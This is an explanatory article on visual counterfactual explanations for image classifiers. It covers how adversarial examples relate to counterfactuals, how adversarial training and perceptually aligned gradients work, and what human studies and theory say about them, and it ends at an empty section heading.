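# Visual counterfactual explanations generated with adversarially robust classifiers

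## What a visual counterfactual is, and why ordinary classifiers do not yield one

A visual counterfactual explanation is an image edited so that a classifier assigns it to a chosen other class, to show what would change the classifier's decision. A classifier here is a neural network that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. For example, in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) alter the pixels of a cougar photograph until a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, assigns it to the class "cheetah". They print a map of the altered pixels beside the edited picture, and in the version they prefer, most of the changes lie on the animal. If spots appear on the coat, the coat pattern probably matters to this classifier. If the grass changes but the cat does not, the classifier may have learned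 something about backgrounds that its developers did not intend.

Counterfactual explanations came from outside computer vision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them for people who face automated decisions. For example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 might learn that they would have received the loan with £45,000. They wanted the explanation to help the applicant understand the decision, contest it, or obtain a better one next time, without having to follow the algorithm's internal logic. For images, understanding the decision usually matters most. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, ask how an X-ray image would need to look for the diagnosis to change. Developers can also use visual counterfactuals to find spurious features,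 such as a watermark, that appear with a class in the training data but are not part of it.

A saliency map, of the kind introduced in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), highlights the areas of an image that count towards a class. A counterfactual shows how the visual evidence would have to change for the classifier to choose a different class. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *FiRe*.

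### The objective and the three criteria

Let x₀ be the original image, k the target class, and f the explained classifier, which gives a probability for every class. A loss L measures how far the classifier is from choosing k. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of k, which is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.1 when it is 90%. A distance d measures how far the edited image x has moved from the original. The counterfactual is the image that solves

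minimise over x:  L(k, f(x)) + λ · d(x₀, x)

where the weight λ sets the price of moving away from the original. Wachter and colleagues themselves put the weight on the loss and raised it step by step until the output came close enough to the target. The two forms trade off the same quantities, since dividing the whole expression by λ moves the weight from one term to the other.

The number λ has no direct interpretation, however, and for this reason Boreiko and colleagues use a related form in which the user fixes the distance in advance:

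maximise over x:  log p(k | x),  with d(x₀, x) ≤ ε and every pixel value between 0 and 1

Here p(k | x) is the probability of the target class and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest allowed distance between the original and edited images. In both forms, a program searches using the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how much the objective would change if that value rose slightly. The program shifts the pixels a small step in the direction that improves the objective, computes the gradient again, and repeats.

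Researchers commonly judge the result by three criteria. The names vary, but Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, use a convenient set:

- Validity: the explained classifier accepts the target class.
- Closeness: the edit stays near the original. Other authors write "proximity" or, when they want few pixels to change, "sparsity".
- Realism: the result looks like a real image. In more technical terms, it lies on or near the data manifold, the low-dimensional set of realistic images within the space of all pixel arrays.

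The criteria conflict. A photograph of some other cheetah would be valid and realistic, but it would differ from the cougar picture in many ways that have nothing to do with the decision. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, illustrates the harm with a loan application. If the alternative applicant differs in both salary and gender, the reader may think gender affected the outcome even where it did not. The unedited cougar picture is perfectly close and realistic, but it explains nothing because the classifier's decision stays the same.

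### Adversarial examples from the same search

Four years before Wachter and colleagues published their objective, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues minimised almost the same expression in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) to look for failures. Their expression was a weighted distance plus the loss for a chosen label, with pixel values held between 0 and 1. The search altered photographs that AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, had recognised correctly. AlexNet then labelled them "ostrich", although they looked just like the originals. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

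Such an image is an adversarial example, an input changed too slightly for people to see a different class but enough to change the classifier's decision. When the attacker picks the new class in advance, the example is targeted, and the objective is the same as for a counterfactual. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0% with distortions of about 0.06. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly.

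Wachter and colleagues called the adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". They warned, however, that a counterfactual must describe a close possible world, and adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They thought researchers would have to characterise that space better before anyone could rely on counterfactuals for natural images.

Researchers still disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, treat them as formally equivalent but different in meaning, because a person understands a change of salary but not a change of one pixel value. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds coincide, and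 bound the distance between their solutions. Freiesleben objects to the equivalence because an adversarial example requires the classifier to make a mistake, while a counterfactual does not. In Freiesleben's thought experiment, the classifier never errs. The search can still turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9, which is a counterfactual, but it can never produce an adversarial example because everything this classifier accepts as a 9 really is a 9.

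Freiesleben's distinction is more useful for images because it shows that the problem is the lack of a term for the true class in the objective. Any pixel change that raises the cheetah score satisfies the objective, whether or not a person would see a cheetah. The three criteria also do little to exclude adversarial examples, which are valid, very close to the original photograph, and just as real to the eye. Boreiko and colleagues therefore add to their definition the requirement that class-specific features of the image must have changed.

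### A linear example

A calculation shows why the search finds an invisible change first. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that the classifier is linear and that its score for "cougar" (its logit, the number before conversion into a probability) exceeds its score for "cheetah" by 5, which makes the odds of cougar over cheetah about 148 to 1. Suppose also that each pixel value has a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 in the difference between the two scores.

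If we change every value by the same small amount δ, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that every change favours the cheetah, the gap shrinks by 150,528 × 0.01 × δ, or about 1,505 δ. It reaches zero at δ ≈ 0.0033, and any larger δ flips the decision. This change is less than one grey level per value, because an ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically shift the gap by only about 0.013.

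Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel value by 0.25, which leaves such digits readable, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The best perturbation followed directly from the classifier's weights and accurately showed which changes affected its output, but it was useless as an explanation because a human observer could not easily see how it related to 3s and 7s.

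Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the same effect. Other researchers have blamed decision boundaries that run close to the data. Recent theory suggests that the weakness does not depend on what a network learns. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that in convolutional networks with random weights a single gradient step usually reaches an adversarial example. The distance required is on the order of the image's length as a vector divided by the square root of its number of values, which is about 388 for an image with 150,528 values. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, and it does not cover trained networks, for which the evidence is experimental. Augustin and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to 96.2% accuracy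 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and small worst-case changes to the images reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. When they tried to make a counterfactual with an ordinary classifier, its confidence in the target class rose sharply at once, but the picture gained only high-frequency noise.

### Distances and budgets

Whether a change counts as small depends on the distance used to measure it. The l1 distance adds up the absolute changes of all pixel values. The l2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The l-infinity distance is the largest absolute change to any single value. In general, the lp distance raises each absolute change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root, so l1.5 lies between l1 and l2.

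In the linear example, the classifier would reach the same tipping point if 500 of the 150,528 values changed from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, and the rest did not change.

| Distance | Every value changes by 0.0033 | 500 values change by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.0033 | 1 |
| l2 | 1.3 | 22 |
| l1.5 | 9.4 | 63 |
| l1 | 500 | 500 |

The diffuse, invisible edit is far smaller than the concentrated one under l2. Under l1 they are the same size here, because all weights have the same magnitude; with unequal weights, the smallest l1 edit changes only the few most influential values. Boreiko and colleagues allow their ImageNet counterfactuals an l2 distance of up to 12, about nine times what the diffuse edit needs. A tighter limit would not help much, since it would exclude visible changes long before it excluded the invisible ones.

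### Adversarial training and the alternative

The search will produce something meaningful only if the cheap route is closed. One way is to change the classifier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ:  the average over training images of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

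Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, such as those within a given l-infinity distance. The inner part searches for the perturbation that increases the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent for the inner search. The program starts at a point within the allowed distance of the training image, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge. After several rounds, the network trains on the resulting image with its original label. The search is not guaranteed to find the worst case, but Mądry and colleagues supported it by restarting it from 100,000 random points for each of several images and finding that the final losses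 clustered tightly. The four main models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still use this kind of adversarial training, with three such steps and an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

That budget is more than enough to defeat the linear classifier above, since the worst perturbation within 4/255 shifts its gap by about 23.6, nearly five times the original lead. To resist it, training would have to shrink the many small weights or widen the gap. On CIFAR-10, Augustin and colleagues obtained 70.4% accuracy under worst-case changes of l2 size 0.5, where the ordinary classifier had 0.0%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 96.2% to 90.8%. When tiny changes spread across many pixels mostly no longer work, an edit has to do more to change the decision. In practice it tends to add features that people associate with the target class, a property usually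 called perceptually aligned gradients.

The other remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a generative model to keep the edit close to realistic images while the classifier being explained steers it. Today the generative model is mostly a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026), research has shifted to this approach because robust classifiers are harder to train and often markedly less accurate.

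With either remedy, the picture may not reflect what the classifier being explained has learned. Augustin and colleagues preferred robust classifiers because they can produce counterfactuals without a second model, and they wanted the classifier itself to learn which changes are meaningful. But the counterfactual then explains the robust classifier. If a hospital uses an ordinary one, the picture describes a different network, which may rely on different features. A generative model can be used with the hospital's own classifier, but the spots on the cheetah may come from the generator, which was trained on many cheetahs, and the classifier may hardly use them. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) object that methods with added generative models neglect the classifier's own feature space and decision boundaries. Combining the remedies does not remove the problem.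 Farid and colleagues examined a diffusion method that uses a guide classifier, a second and adversarially robust network that helps to steer the edit, and found that the guide confounded the counterfactuals.

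## Evidence that robust classifiers have gradients people can read

Researchers use the name "perceptually aligned gradients" for three different observations. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, separate them:

- Highlighting: the gradient at a given image is large on the features that matter for the class and small on distracting parts.
- Generation: a program that follows the gradient towards a class for many steps adds features of that class to the image.
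- Sharpening: the average of the gradients at many noisy copies of an image, known as SmoothGrad, gives a sharper picture than an ordinary network's single gradient.

Counterfactuals need gradients that can generate the features of another class, not just highlight the right place. A gradient could mark a cougar's whole coat without containing any hint of spots. Sharpening a gradient map gives the weakest evidence about the classifier in use. Averaging a network's gradients over random noise produces a sharper map, but this is the gradient of a different classifier, whose output is the original output averaged over the same noise. A good-looking map may also have little to do with any classifier. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, cite earlier tests in which several methods with better-looking maps kept producing the same maps after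 the testers randomised the network.

### The first observations

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found the effect while studying the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges related ImageNet classes into a few animal groups such as "dog" and "crab". They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, only clipping and rescaling the values. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features of the object.

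Tsipras and colleagues then searched for the image with the highest loss within a much larger distance of the original than they had used in training. On Restricted ImageNet, they trained with an l2 radius of 1 and searched within a radius of 40. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a distance of 1 changes each value by less than one grey level, and a distance of 40 changes it by about 26. The search produced noisy versions of the original with the ordinary networks, but with the robust ones the result often looked like a picture of another class, although the search did not target a particular class. They judged these results by eye and called their experiments exploratory.

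Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned the observation into a method. They gave the search a target class and used one robust classifier per dataset, a standard ResNet-50 convolutional network, with no generative model. To make a picture, they started from a blurry image drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the photographs of a class. They then adjusted the image for 60 steps to raise the score of that class, keeping it within an l2 distance of 40 from the starting image.

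The resulting ImageNet pictures beat BigGAN, then a leading image generator, on Inception Score (259 against 233), which rewards images that a standard classifier recognises with confidence. They did much worse on Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4), which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Santurkar and colleagues explain the gap by noting that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too and so inflate the Inception Score. A second classifier used to check a counterfactual could be fooled in the same way. The classifier used to make these pictures was right on only 45% of ImageNet images, so readable gradients do not require high accuracy.

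Robust classifiers could also repair images and convert them from one domain to another. To repair an image, the researchers replaced a square patch with the image's average colour, then raised the score of the true class while penalising changes outside the patch. Most repairs resembled the original, and the failures were either plausible but different or plainly wrong. To convert images, the researchers trained a separate classifier on each pair of domains, such as horses and zebras, and edited with a budget of 60. The edits changed colour, texture and stripes.

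Readable gradients let a person see what a classifier has learned, which may not be the class itself. For example, a horse-and-zebra classifier trained with an l-infinity budget seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and edits from zebra to horse gave no plausible horse. The edits failed as image conversion but were useful as counterfactuals because they exposed a spurious feature.

### Other routes to robustness, and smaller doses

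These experiments all used adversarial training, so the effect could have come from that procedure and not from robustness. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, who gave the property its name, tried randomized smoothing instead. A smoothed classifier averages a network's output over many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise:

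f̂(x) = average of f(x + ε), with ε drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

A classifier built by randomized smoothing is guaranteed to keep the same decision within some l2 distance of the image. Kaur and colleagues trained the underlying ImageNet network on images with added noise (standard deviation σ = 0.5), without adversarial examples. They estimated each gradient from 20 noise samples and edited images with an l2 budget of 40. The edits resembled the target classes, as those from an adversarially trained network did, while an ordinary network gave only grainy copies of the original images. With σ at 1.0, the edits tended to form one coherent object, while at 0.25 features of the class were scattered across the picture. Even good results often lacked overall coherence. One generated solar dish, for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. The results were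 again judged by eye, but they make it unlikely that adversarial training is the only cause of readable gradients.

It is less clear how much robustness the effect needs. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at four l-infinity radii and attacked each with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The table shows the percentage of images each network still classified correctly.

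| Training radius | Unaltered images | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary) | 90.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 90.95 | 34.33 | 4.53 |
| 2/255 | 90.88 | 50.76 | 14.41 |
| 4/255 | 89.79 | 61.28 | 27.30 |
| 8/255 | 87.25 | 73.99 | 47.37 |

At every radius, including 1/255, the gradients followed the object, and large edits turned cats into dogs and trucks into cars. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that networks with little robustness can have aligned gradients. If this holds generally, a classifier could gain readable gradients with almost no loss of accuracy. But the network trained at 1/255 still had some robustness, since it kept a third of its accuracy under the attack at 4/255, while the ordinary network kept none. The result therefore shows that a little robustness can be enough for readable gradients on images of 32 by 32 pixels, when the gradients are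 judged by eye. Tests with human subjects on larger images, described below, gave less favourable results for small radii.

### Whether the gradient marks the right pixels

Shah and colleagues tested gradient highlighting without relying on human visual judgment. They ranked the pixels of every training image by the size of the gradient, then trained one new network on only the top fraction of pixels and another on only the bottom fraction. If large gradients mark the informative pixels, the first network should be more accurate than the second.

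For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were the more informative ones whenever Shah and colleagues kept less than 40% of the pixels. Gradients of adversarially trained networks passed the test on all four datasets, and a larger training budget widened the margin. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the method. Nobody knows which features the original network uses on real photographs, and a new network may find others.

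They therefore built a dataset in which the part of each image that determines the class is known. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern that carries no information. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern almost never changed a decision, so both kinds of network relied on the digit. Yet the ordinary network's gradient highlighted both blocks, while the robust network's highlighted only the digit.

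The probable reason is feature leakage, Shah and colleagues' term for a gradient that is also large where the digit appears in other images. When they always put the digit at the top, the ordinary classifier's gradient marked it correctly. They also proved, for a very wide network with one hidden layer, that the gradient can be equally large at every position where the informative feature may occur. An ordinary classifier can therefore rely on the right feature even when its gradient highlights the wrong place. The test is good evidence that robust gradients find relevant locations, but it uses only the gradient's size at each pixel, so it cannot show whether an edit along the gradient would draw a digit.

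Srinivas and colleagues also compared the gradient with the direction that, according to a diffusion model, makes an image more typical of its class. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which other researchers had found to match human judgement well. On CIFAR-10, with several kinds of robust training, similarity rose with the strength of the training, peaked at an intermediate level, and then fell. Accuracy dropped steeply at excessive strengths. Very strong training had the same effect on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Srinivas and colleagues attribute the pattern to off-manifold robustness. Their measure is biased, because a classifier that relied on blue sky to recognise horses would probably score badly even if its gradient showed the sky clearly.

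### Vision-language models and transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional classifiers. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) extended part of it to 38 systems, including vision-language models, which relate images to text, and large vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They reduced each image and its gradient to edge maps and scored how well the two maps agreed. In pairs of comparable systems, the one with the higher score was also more robust under attack 83.72% of the time, averaged over eight test conditions, where guessing would give about 50%. Agreement fell substantially when they shuffled the positions of the gradient values.

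The link between robustness and readable structure therefore extends well beyond the networks of 2018, though about one pair in six was ranked in the wrong order. But edge agreement is a modest form of highlighting, because a gradient that traced every outline in the picture, including the background, would score well without providing any information about the target class. Wang and colleagues also regard a general theory of the link as an open problem.

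*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adversarially fine-tuning CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, brings its similarity judgements closer to those of people who choose which of two images is more like a third. The same holds for DINO, an image network trained without labels. These results are encouraging for alignment with human perception in general, but they concern distances between images, not gradients, and the paper leaves guiding generative models to future work.

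Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) provide the most direct comparison for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, they trained small transformers on CIFAR-10 from scratch and found that adversarial training gave less convincing edits than their own method, which trains the gradients directly.

### From aligned gradients to robustness

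Ganz and colleagues designed that method to test the converse, that a network with aligned gradients becomes robust even if it is never trained on perturbed images. They added a term to the usual training loss that penalises, for every class, the angle between the classifier's gradient and a reference gradient that points towards that class.

The difficulty is finding the reference. The simplest choices were the direction from the training image to one arbitrary picture of the class, or to the average of all its pictures. A better choice comes from Bayes' rule:

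gradient of log p(class | image) = gradient of log p(image | class) − gradient of log p(image)

A diffusion model can estimate both terms on the right, one with the class as input and one without it. The researchers made these estimates at medium noise levels. At high noise the gradient no longer relates to the specific image, and at low noise the two estimates nearly cancel.

They tested the networks with AutoAttack, an ensemble of strong attacks that needs no hand-tuned settings. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent. "Aligned" means training with the diffusion-based reference.

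| Network and training | Unaltered images | l2, 0.5 | l-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, aligned | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial (l2) | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Transformer, ordinary | 80.51 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Transformer, aligned | 85.75 | 61.02 | 22.10 |
| Transformer, adversarial (l2) | 72.81 | 42.99 | 8.13 |

Accuracy under a strong attack rose from 0% to 55.39%, a large effect for a network trained only on unaltered images. When Ganz and colleagues increased the weight of the alignment term, the edits became more readable and the network more robust. Against l2 changes twice as large, the aligned ResNet kept 30.43% accuracy, compared with 18.81% for the adversarially trained one. However, alignment lowered ordinary accuracy by 15 points, which is a large loss. The transformer results look even better, but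 CIFAR-10 is a small dataset for a transformer, and adversarial training works poorly in that setting.

The experiments show that the connection between readable gradients and robustness runs both ways in practice, but not that a classifier with readable gradients is always robust, so "imply" is a strong word for this result. Using one arbitrary picture per class as the reference already gave the ResNet 46.63% accuracy under the l2 attack, although the direction towards a single picture is a crude guide to what people associate with a class. Part of the gain may therefore come from making the gradients of different images agree, whatever those gradients depict.

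### Tests with people

So far, mostly the researchers themselves have judged readability, and they knew the target class. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the edits on 119 people recruited online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants then chose one of the nine animal groups of Restricted ImageNet. The edits were made with four ResNet-50 networks, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially at l2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. The main comparisons used l2 edit budgets of up to 30, which is about 20 grey levels per pixel value if spread evenly. Random noise of that size does not disturb human recognition, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart by the same measure.

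In one experiment, the search only had to move the network away from the correct class. At a budget of 30, edits from the radius-3 network led people to abandon the original category in about 90% of cases, while edits from the ordinary network hardly affected them. Another experiment was closer to a counterfactual because the search had a target class. People chose that class about 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target class with the same budget had no effect. The result held for photographs from the internet (55%).

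This experiment is the strongest evidence for generation, because the viewers did not know the target and the control conditions did not produce the effect. But a viewer who must pick one of nine animals may choose "crab" for a dog with something like claws without finding the picture realistic. When the search started from pure noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, though the images for some classes were often unconvincing. The categories are also far apart, so the experiment provides little evidence about fine distinctions such as cougar and cheetah. For the same disruption, people needed a change about twice as large as a separately trained robust network did, so an edit may change a classifier's label well before it is large enough to change a person's.

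The radius mattered much more than in Aggarwal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Edits from the radius-1 network affected people's judgements far less than those from the radius-3 network, and ranked below even the blended photographs in efficiency. Radius 10 worked, but less efficiently than radius 3. Tsipras and colleagues had used radius 1 on the same animal groups and, with a somewhat larger budget for the edits, found them convincing by eye. This disagreement is a reason to trust the viewers' choices over the researchers' impressions. Gaziv and colleagues also found that networks trained with an l-infinity budget changed human judgements significantly less than those trained with l2.

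Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people could recognise objects in a different kind of image. They started from noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations in a chosen layer of the network as a given photograph did. Later layers then respond to the two images in nearly the same way. If the network discarded only the information that people discard, people should recognise the object in both images.

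When the researchers matched a late layer of an ordinary network, people sorting the images into 16 categories did little better than chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Changes to training or architecture, some intended to improve robustness, made the images more recognisable. But in every network tested, images matched at a late layer remained much harder to recognise than natural ones. A network's resistance to adversarial examples also did not fully explain how recognisable its images were.

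The two studies are compatible. Gaziv and colleagues show that following a robust classifier's gradient can produce features people recognise, while Feather and colleagues show that the classifier will also accept many images in which people recognise nothing. A readable counterfactual is therefore one of many changes that would be enough to alter the classifier's decision, and it does not establish that the classifier and the viewer use the same concept of a cheetah.

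### A check on a few images

Readability depends on the training radius, the norm and the dataset, so it is worth testing a classifier before building explanations on it. The test is a targeted edit with a large budget. For 224 by 224 images with values between 0 and 1, an l2 budget of 40, with 60 steps of length 1, is reasonable and close to what Santurkar and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues used. The program uses projected gradient descent, as in adversarial training, but raises the target class's logit and rescales each gradient to length 1. Kaur and colleagues got better pictures from the logit than from the usual loss.

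About ten photographs are enough, but they and the target classes should be chosen at random, because hand-picked pairs make the method look better than it is. Some target classes should look very different from the original photograph, since a cougar already looks much like a cheetah. Making the same edits with an ordinary network of the same architecture shows what failure looks like on these images.

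The test passes if the target probability rises and the picture gains parts or textures that someone could name without being told the target, such as stripes, a beak or a shell, even if the object is distorted or appears twice. It fails if the probability rises, often close to 1, but the picture is only a grainy copy of the original. Scattered eyes or patches of fur are a weak pass and suggest that the classifier needs more robust training. If the probability does not rise, the search has failed, and the picture gives no information about the gradients until the step size and the code have been checked. A clear picture of the wrong thing, such as blue sky for "horse", still passes because the gradients are readable, but the classifier may be relying on the wrong features.

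A colleague who does not know the targets should name the classes, choosing from a short list. A few misses are not a concern, because viewers in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues missed the target about 40% of the time with the best network at a budget of 30.

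## Why robustness makes gradients look like image features

Ordinary training leaves much of a classifier's gradient undetermined. The training images lie on or near the data manifold, so the loss depends on how the output changes between realistic images. It hardly depends on how the output responds to noise that photographs don't contain, so a network can have steep slopes in those directions and still classify every training image correctly. Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training makes gradients readable by flattening these slopes. They prove two theorems, one about slopes and one about an ideal classifier, and rely on two hypotheses to connect the theorems to trained networks and human perception.

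### Slopes along the manifold and away from it

Some small changes to an image x on the manifold, such as slightly different lighting or pose, keep it realistic. The directions of these changes form the tangent space, which has far fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values. Any noise u is the sum of a part inside the tangent space and a part u_off at right angles to it. The gradient g splits into g_on and g_off in the same way.

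Let f be the classifier's output for one class. Srinivas and colleagues define two ratios:

off-manifold robustness:  ρ₁ = average of [f(x + u_off) − f(x)]² / average of [f(x + u) − f(x)]²

on-manifold gradient alignment:  ρ₂ = |g_off|² / |g|²

If ρ₁ is near 0, the unrealistic part of the noise barely changes the output. If ρ₂ is 0, the gradient lies in the tangent space.

The first theorem is that the two ratios are equal for very small Gaussian noise. By a first-order Taylor expansion, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately g · u. If the noise u has standard deviation σ in every pixel value, the average of (g · u)² is σ²|g|². For the off-manifold noise, only g_off affects the product, so the average is σ²|g_off|². Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ² and leaves |g_off|² / |g|², which is ρ₂. The approximation becomes exact as σ approaches 0.

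In a simple example, each image has only two pixel values, and all realistic images lie on a horizontal line. The classifier's output has a slope of 3 along the line and 4 perpendicular to it, so the perpendicular share of the squared gradient is 16 / (9 + 16) = 16/25. A gradient step of length 1 moves the image 0.6 along the line and 0.8 away from it, so most of the step leads away from realistic images. If training cuts the slope away from the line to 1, the share falls to 1 / (9 + 1) = 1/10, and the same step moves the image 0.95 along the line and only 0.32 away. The classifier's outputs on realistic images are unchanged, but its gradient now points mostly towards other realistic images.

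Because the theorem is an equivalence, it also suggests that aligning a network's gradients should make it more robust, as Ganz and colleagues found. When they added their alignment term to existing kinds of adversarial training, robustness rose by up to 5.25%. But the theorem describes one small step, and a counterfactual search takes dozens. For larger changes, the result depends on how strongly the manifold curves, so the theorem does not guarantee that later steps stay near realistic images.

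### Signal and distractor

A gradient in the tangent space may still be of little use. For example, making the grass behind a cougar greener is a realistic change, but it has nothing to do with the cat. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the class, and a distractor, the rest. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels such that everything outside it is statistically independent of the class. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same variety of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

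The second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best classifier anyone could build with perfect knowledge of how the images of each class are distributed. Its gradient for class i is

gradient of log p(i | x) = gradient of log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) · gradient of log p(x | j)

The last term is an average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives a picture a 40% probability of showing a cheetah and a 60% probability of showing a cougar. At a background pixel, the gradients of log p(x | j) are the same for both classes, say 0.7. The average is then also 0.7, and the classifier's gradient for "cheetah" is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. At a pixel on the coat, the gradients might be 2 for the cheetah and −1 for the cougar. The average is then 0.2, and the classifier's gradient for "cheetah" is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. Because the gradient is zero on the background, which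 is the distractor here, it lies on what Srinivas and colleagues call the signal manifold.

The proof makes the strong assumption that the gradients of all the class distributions lie in the tangent space of one shared manifold. If cougars and cheetahs occupied two separate parallel lines, each blurred slightly so that points between them had nonzero probability, the ideal gradient would point from one line to the other, at right angles to both.

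The division into signal and distractor also fails for some datasets. Ordinary pictures of handwritten digits have an empty background, so there is nothing to separate. In datasets with many diverse classes, the background usually carries information about the class. Srinivas and colleagues give the example of a dataset that mixes natural photographs with pictures of deep space, where a black, starry background indicates the class. No set of pixels is independent of the class, so the whole image is signal, and even a perfect classifier's gradient would not single out the object. ImageNet, with its thousand classes, probably comes close to this case. The definition of signal is also purely statistical, so a watermark that correlates with one class counts as signal, and a gradient that shows the watermark satisfies the theorem.

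### From the ideal classifier to trained ones

Neither theorem is about a trained network or a human viewer. Srinivas and colleagues bridge the gap with two hypotheses:

- Gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold.
- Robust classifiers are off-manifold robust with respect to the signal manifold.

The hypothesis that robustness makes a classifier's gradients look like image features is surprising because robust training treats all directions alike. Adversarial training with an l2 budget, for example, searches a ball around each image without distinguishing realistic changes from unrealistic ones. Srinivas and colleagues offer two arguments for the hypothesis.

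One argument considers a simpler form of robust training, which adds a penalty λ|g|² = λ|g_on|² + λ|g_off|² to the usual loss. In the two-dimensional example, the penalty starts at 25λ. Cutting the off-manifold slope from 4 to 1 lowers the penalty by 15λ without raising the usual loss on the training images. Cutting the on-manifold slope from 3 to 1 lowers it by 8λ, but raises the usual loss because the classifier needs that slope to separate realistic images of different classes. Training should therefore flatten the off-manifold slopes first, and any later flattening along the manifold should reduce accuracy. The argument is exact only where the signal and data manifolds coincide.

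The other argument applies to linear classifiers, where a penalty on the size of the weights makes the weight vector a weighted sum of training images. If all images lie in a flat subspace, so does the weight vector, and changing an image at right angles to that subspace has no effect on the output. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for deep networks and rely on experiments.

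### Measurements and the three regimes

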